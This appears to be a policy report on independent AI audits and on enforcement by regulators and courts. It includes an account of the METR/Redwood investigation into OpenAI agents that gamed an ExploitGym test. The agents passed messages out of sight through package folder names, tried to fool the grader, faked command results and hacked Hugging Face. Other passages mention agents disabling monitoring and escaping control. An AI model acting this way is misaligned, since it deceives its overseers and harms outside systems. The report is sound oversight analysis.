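| The model has no hidden objective | A clean audit by a team with the weights and training data that has found planted objectives in similar models | Objectives that are harder to find than the planted ones; no current method can verify this claim |

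## Using independent auditors

Much of the evidence about a safety claim is confidential, and few people could interpret it even if it were public. For example, a developer won't publish a model's weights so that outsiders can search for a hidden objective. Independent auditors can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that other people can rely on, as accountants do with a company's books.

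Suppose a developer writes in its model report that staff review the logs of its internal agents every night. Readers can't check this, but an auditor can choose 50 nights at random and ask for the records. If staff reviewed the logs on only 41 of those nights, the claim is false. A regulator with the right powers could do the same, but it would need enough specialists to repeat the work at every company every year. If auditors do the routine checking, officials can concentrate on the problems that turn up. Officials are still necessary because an auditor can't fine a developer or order it to change anything.

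### Four levels of assurance

How much readers can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and what she had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
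| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous work; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
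| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also short-notice inspections, several independent teams and tests of the hardware for tampering | Nobody has compromised the chip supply chain, found an unknown flaw in the cryptography or invented a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to a limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. They can also miss whole systems, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". For example, a company could pass an AAL-1 audit of its main chatbot while running a riskier model internally. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one such model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

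Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They estimate that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. An AAL-3 auditor has to account for the company's computing closely enough to notice a large secret training run, and needs software that detects undisclosed changes to a model. Neither capability is reliable yet. AAL-4 also needs logs that nobody can alter without being detected and chips that can prove what they ran, even when their owner is rich and determined to cheat. When Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested protected hardware for evaluations, they used only small systems that weren't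 in commercial use.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 also face organisational obstacles. At AAL-3, a company would have to let outsiders read its internal communications about safety as staff write them. AAL-4 would probably require government involvement and security clearances, since its most likely use is to verify an agreement between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

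### The schemes adopted in 2026

| Scheme | What it obliges | Progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year and publish a summary | The duty begins on January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for independent verification organisations and designate those that qualify; developers need not use them | Governor Newsom signed it on September 9; the agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria |
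| California AB 1405 | The state must keep a register of AI auditors, who should be objective and independent of the companies they assess | Signed the same day; the register is due in 2029 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators; the pledge is voluntary | Signed on September 29; Anthropic has since announced evaluators |
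| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies | A team from METR has started at Anthropic; OpenAI's progress is unclear |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit. California's two laws may help Illinois indirectly, because companies will need to find qualified auditors and California will have vetted some.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to cover very different amounts of scrutiny. An evaluator who tests one model for a week does much less than an auditor who examines the whole company.

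Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion alone puts the arrangement below AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine anything.

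METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works apart from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the middle tier will have less access but similar publication rights, while those in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If its review never appears, the work may be unfinished or Anthropic may have refused permission.

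The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who visits once also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all its models. (Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound.)

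Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the scheme is voluntary.

OpenAI has allowed deep access for particular projects. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The work was useful, but the team wasn't permanent. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

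### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The fullest public example of outside scrutiny in 2026 is METR's and Redwood's investigation of the July attack. OpenAI asked for it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

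OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 onwards. OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and kept breaking into the company's systems after July 13, but the investigators couldn't examine those events.

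At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In a more direct test of completeness than most AI disclosures get, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the new transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

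The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to break into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages by creating folders whose names were the messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

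Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task. They would have passed if they had submitted the codes, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

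The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. Under California's SB 53, whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends largely on whether the agents deceived the company. The fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents mainly aimed to trick the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The findings therefore strengthen the argument that OpenAI had to file a report, but don't settle it.

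Even within the agreed scope, the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore couldn't test whether different instructions would change its behavior. They thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the message board's records, but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20.

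The investigators also had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

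A reader of the report on LessWrong argued that the investigation shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. OpenAI could indeed remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. However, the investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved for one week in July, but not that OpenAI has fixed the problem, which the investigators weren't asked to check.

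### Who pays and who sets the scope

Financial auditing shows what can happen when a client pays its auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

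Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

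A similar fund would suit frontier AI. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator could appoint the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but don't settle on a particular one.

In other fields, auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees. If an audit costs $1 million, the firm would need at least $10 million in annual fees to stay within the 10 percent limit. Few firms could earn that much by auditing only frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher or that firms could also take other kinds of work. A developer changing auditors after a critical report and an auditor never having written one are both reasons for suspicion.

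Refusing payment makes auditors less dependent on companies, but they still need to be invited in. In a footnote, the METR and Redwood investigators acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have to consider that risk.

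A client that sets the scope of an audit can keep the auditor away from its worst problems without hiding any documents. This usually shows in a list of exclusions that includes what readers most want to know, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. New York City's hiring law creates the same risk because it does not define the scope of its audits. In financial auditing, if a client withholds important evidence, the auditor must qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals, and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

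### Old findings and scarce experts

Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an audit of a factory may stay accurate for a year. Suppose an Illinois auditor approves a developer's controls in January, and the developer gives its internal agents internet access in March. The next audit isn't due until the following January. Readers can spot this problem by checking whether a report identifies the model version it covers and lists the changes that would make it obsolete.

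METR handled this well in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies' internal agents. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations outside their company's control but couldn't make them very hard to shut down, and warned that this could change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents worked together for days before anyone stopped them.

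In aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the conditions of its certificate has to apply for an amendment. An AI audit could similarly lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident when it happens, and using software to watch for smaller changes in between. That would cost more than an annual audit, and people would still have to investigate the software's alerts.

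Finding those people may be the hardest part. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, yet three people investigated the Hugging Face attack and six work inside Anthropic. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5, the second more than two months after the report. This small organisation has also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public knows about all four companies.

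Many of the people who could audit AI companies have worked for them and still own shares in them. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, but letting them judge their former employers would make the audits hard to trust. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but let former employees do narrow technical jobs if they disclose their interests. Accounting and security firms could supply other skills under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. New firms would also need strong security, since attackers could steal a company's secrets from its auditor's computers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

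### Auditing against a vague standard

Accountants compare a company's books with detailed rules that the company didn't write. Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for this. In Illinois, auditors will have to judge developers largely against the developers' own safety frameworks. If a framework promises "appropriate" monitoring, an auditor can truthfully report that the company complied, whether it reviews its logs every night or once a quarter.

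Very precise standards may lead companies to do only what the auditor measures. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the goals fixed and updating the methods often. For example, the goal could be that a company detects serious misbehaviour by its agents in time to stop it. This year's method might be to plant 100 fake incidents and count how many the staff catch within a day, and next year's could be harder.

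An oversight body can test whether a standard is too vague by giving two audit teams the same evidence. If one team passes the company and the other fails it, either the standard needs rewriting or one of the teams did poor work. The body also has to inspect ordinary audits. Financial auditors in the US had been under federal inspection for two decades by 2023, yet that year the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support at least part of its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since the board chooses many of the audits it inspects because they look risky.

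AI auditing does not yet have a body that inspects the auditors. California's SB 813 comes closest, because it lets a state agency regulate the auditors it designates. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that prefers a less demanding auditor can hire one outside it.

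## Enforcement by regulators and courts

An auditor can report that a developer's staff skipped 9 of 50 log reviews, but only an official or a court can penalize the company. Attorneys general enforce the three American frontier laws, and the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. By early December 2026, none of these enforcers had announced a penalty under these laws. The biggest American case so far, which California brought against OpenAI in November, relies instead on a general consumer protection statute and the much older law of public nuisance.

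### The enforcers and their resources

| Rules | Who enforces them | Public action by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The Attorney General, who alone can sue for its penalties | No announced claim for its penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Each state's Attorney General | Neither takes effect until January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Requests for information since August, with more questions for Anthropic and OpenAI in November; no finding of a breach |
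| California AB 2013, on training data | The act names no agency; the Attorney General can use general consumer law | No announced enforcement; xAI is challenging the act |
| Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An inquiry into several AI developers |
| New York City Local Law 144, on hiring software | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | 32 companies examined and one problem found, according to the state's 2025 review |

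These bodies are small compared with the companies they oversee. In 2025 the FTC had roughly 1,200 employees and a budget of about $425 million to police most of the American economy. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in four days. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but some of them promote the use of AI rather than supervise models. New York has put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which at least has experience examining banks and insurers.

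California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the case against OpenAI, lists eight state lawyers under his name. The Criterion AI, an unsigned blog, reports that Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its knowledge of AI. Lawyers can compare a company's promises with its emails, but they need engineers to tell them whether a test log is complete.

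An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency had opened an inquiry, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Its power to fine is weaker, because it generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

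SB 53 gives neither the public nor watchdog groups a right to sue over a missing or false disclosure. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it couldn't sue under the act. California's companion chatbot law does let an injured person sue, for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. People can also sue under ordinary injury law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over one mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

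### What a penalty costs a large developer

A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns about $76,000 a minute, so the maximum penalties look like this:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 or 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days ($1.2 billion) |
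| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000 per violation | 8 seconds |

Only the EU's maximum fine rises with the size of the company. That maximum also applies if a developer gives the Commission misleading information or refuses to let it evaluate a model, so a company can't avoid an inspection by paying a small fine.

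The American figures depend on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to review its agents' logs every night, and staff miss 66 nights in a year. A court could count this as one violation or 66, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $66 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, and 480,000 to match the EU's $1.2 billion.

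A court can count hundreds of thousands of violations in one case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but had counted each piece of misleading material the company circulated as a violation. An AI developer that publishes one misleading safety report on its website would probably argue that it had made one statement, while the state would want to count the people who relied on it.

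### Why a developer may prefer the fine

Disclosing something honestly can cost a developer far more than the penalty for hiding it. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data include copyrighted material. According to Mondaq, a developer that answers "yes" alerts rights holders that their work may be in the data, and they can later argue that the company was on notice. Copyright lawsuits can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle one over pirated books.

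Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 pirated books. If it says so, it can expect to pay authors $300 million at the same rate. If it hides the books, there is a 20 percent chance that someone finds out, and it then has to pay the $300 million plus a fine, F. On average, hiding costs as much as honesty only if

0.2 × ($300 million + F) = $300 million, so F = $1.2 billion

With a smaller fine, the company would still be better off hiding its records. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference here, and a fine of $2,500 would make even less. But if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a fine of $75 million would be enough to deter the company. Legislators who can't agree on very large fines can therefore get much of the same effect by giving someone the right to inspect the records.

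The example leaves out some of the company's reasons to be honest. Concealment can persuade a court that the company acted wilfully, which raises the maximum damages for copying a registered work to $150,000. Customers and staff may also leave. But companies have the same incentive to hide worrying safety results, because future plaintiffs could quote them.

Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, though not if they committed a crime or caused an accident. Legislators could similarly stop plaintiffs from using an AI company's incident report in court, while letting them prove the same facts with other evidence. Victims would lose a useful document, so this is worthwhile only if it leads companies to report much more.

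### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving its models. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to continuing to work with his office. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters, it was the first suit by a state over the attacks.

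The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, removed their usual protections for testing and put them in an environment they could escape from. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

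According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes these as "at least 80 cyber incidents", though an agent can escape its controls without breaking into anyone's computer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

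The suit makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** The law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

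The nuisance claim is the less predictable of the two. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and OpenAI can argue that its agents never touched most Californians' computers. But California courts have already applied the law far more broadly. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million.

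### The subpoena and OpenAI's reply

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI's answers consisted of "a smattering of publicly available information", some company blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. It says OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knows of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions".

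OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over something every major AI laboratory has found. He also pointed to the company's technical report, the separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

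The point about other laboratories has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. That may make OpenAI's practices look less unusual, but it doesn't show that its promises to the public were true. The published reports are also a weak answer to the obstruction charge, because the independent investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is central to the state's case. To judge who is right, an outsider would need to see both Bonta's questions and everything OpenAI sent back.

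Bonta's use of OpenAI's own publications as evidence also shows why companies hesitate to publish bad news. He cites the company's October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no ruling on them has been reported. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until the second half of December.

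### What the suit means for SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Neither the complaint's introduction nor Bonta's announcement of the suit mentions SB 53, although he had said in September that California was working to hold developers accountable under it. The case has only two claims, so the state apparently isn't seeking SB 53's own penalties. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

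This doesn't mean that OpenAI complied with SB 53, since the general law is easier to use here. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people. Whether the attack was a reportable incident under SB 53 depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but the state can bring a nuisance claim without settling that question. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies is the closest to an SB 53 claim, but under that act the state would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's official framework and were specific enough to break.

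SB 53 may still help in cases like this one. Consumer law can punish a company for a misleading safety promise, but it doesn't generally make the company promise anything. SB 53 requires large developers to put their safety practices in writing, and a prosecutor can then compare those documents with what happened.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 does not specifically require either. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a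 developer that takes in $40 billion a year. The court order and the profits therefore matter more than the penalty, unless the state can persuade the court to count each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

A lawsuit also lets the state's lawyers demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. SB 53 itself gives officials no comparable powers. But a lawsuit may take years, and the judge may keep much of the evidence secret to protect OpenAI's business.

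If the case settles, California could ask OpenAI to accept an independent auditor, which SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, does not require. The August settlement with Meta over harm to children, which the California Attorney General values at $17 billion, requires such an auditor to oversee the company's compliance.

Other states are using similar laws. Florida's suit, filed in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, has ten counts and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable. An executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to read a safety report than one whose company would pay a penalty equal to a few seconds of its revenue.

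### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies can also challenge a disclosure law itself in court. On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the act takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj considers the suit worth following because companies could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws.

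The federal district court refused to suspend the act while the case continues, according to the privacy association IAPP, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal was still pending on July 24, 2026, when the Open Markets Institute (2026) announced that it had joined a brief supporting the law. The refusal favors California, but it isn't a final decision on whether the act is constitutional.

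In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that the government might owe a pesticide company compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. A federal appeals court went further in 2002 and struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. An AI developer could argue that a detailed list of its training data deserves similar protection.

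AB 2013 requires much less than a full account of how a model is trained. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the state denies that the law requires companies to reveal trade secrets. This is a strong legal defence, but the less the state says the law requires, the easier it is for companies to comply with a few general sentences, as Google did.

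The argument about speech could affect more laws. American courts usually let a state require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, such as a soup's ingredients. They are much more skeptical of laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. California says AB 2013 requires only "factual and commercial information".

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show that the First Amendment can limit what transparency laws require companies to report. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their views on controversial questions. California later agreed not to enforce it. In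 *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments went to the state and not to the public, so confidentiality alone doesn't protect a law from a First Amendment challenge.

A developer could use both decisions to challenge SB 53, which requires companies to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and where they set their danger thresholds. The state could answer that the law asks about a company's own product and safety procedures, and that whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is a more factual question than what counts as hate speech. The state's argument seems stronger, but a requirement to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable would be easier to challenge than a requirement to report how many test questions the model answered.

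American legislators therefore have a legal reason to ask for facts such as dates, test scores and the number of incidents. Access rights also raise fewer free-speech problems, because a company that hands over an existing log isn't expressing an opinion. The company can still object that the demand is too broad, and it must normally have a chance to ask a judge to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

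### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could cancel state transparency laws through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

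California could keep its stricter rules under a federal law that set only a minimum standard, but not under one that set a maximum. Congress is debating the same question in children's online safety. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would let states go further, while Bonta says the House version could stop them. In September, he and other attorneys general asked Congress to explicitly protect stricter state laws and to provide federal oversight of AI testing, with investigators who have direct access to companies' books and records.

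Federal legislation could also strengthen verification. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models, which California doesn't require. If Congress passed that proposal and also overrode SB 53, auditors would learn more about each company, but the public might no longer be able to read its safety framework. If Congress overrode only AI-specific laws, California's suit against OpenAI might be unaffected, since it relies on laws that apply to every business.
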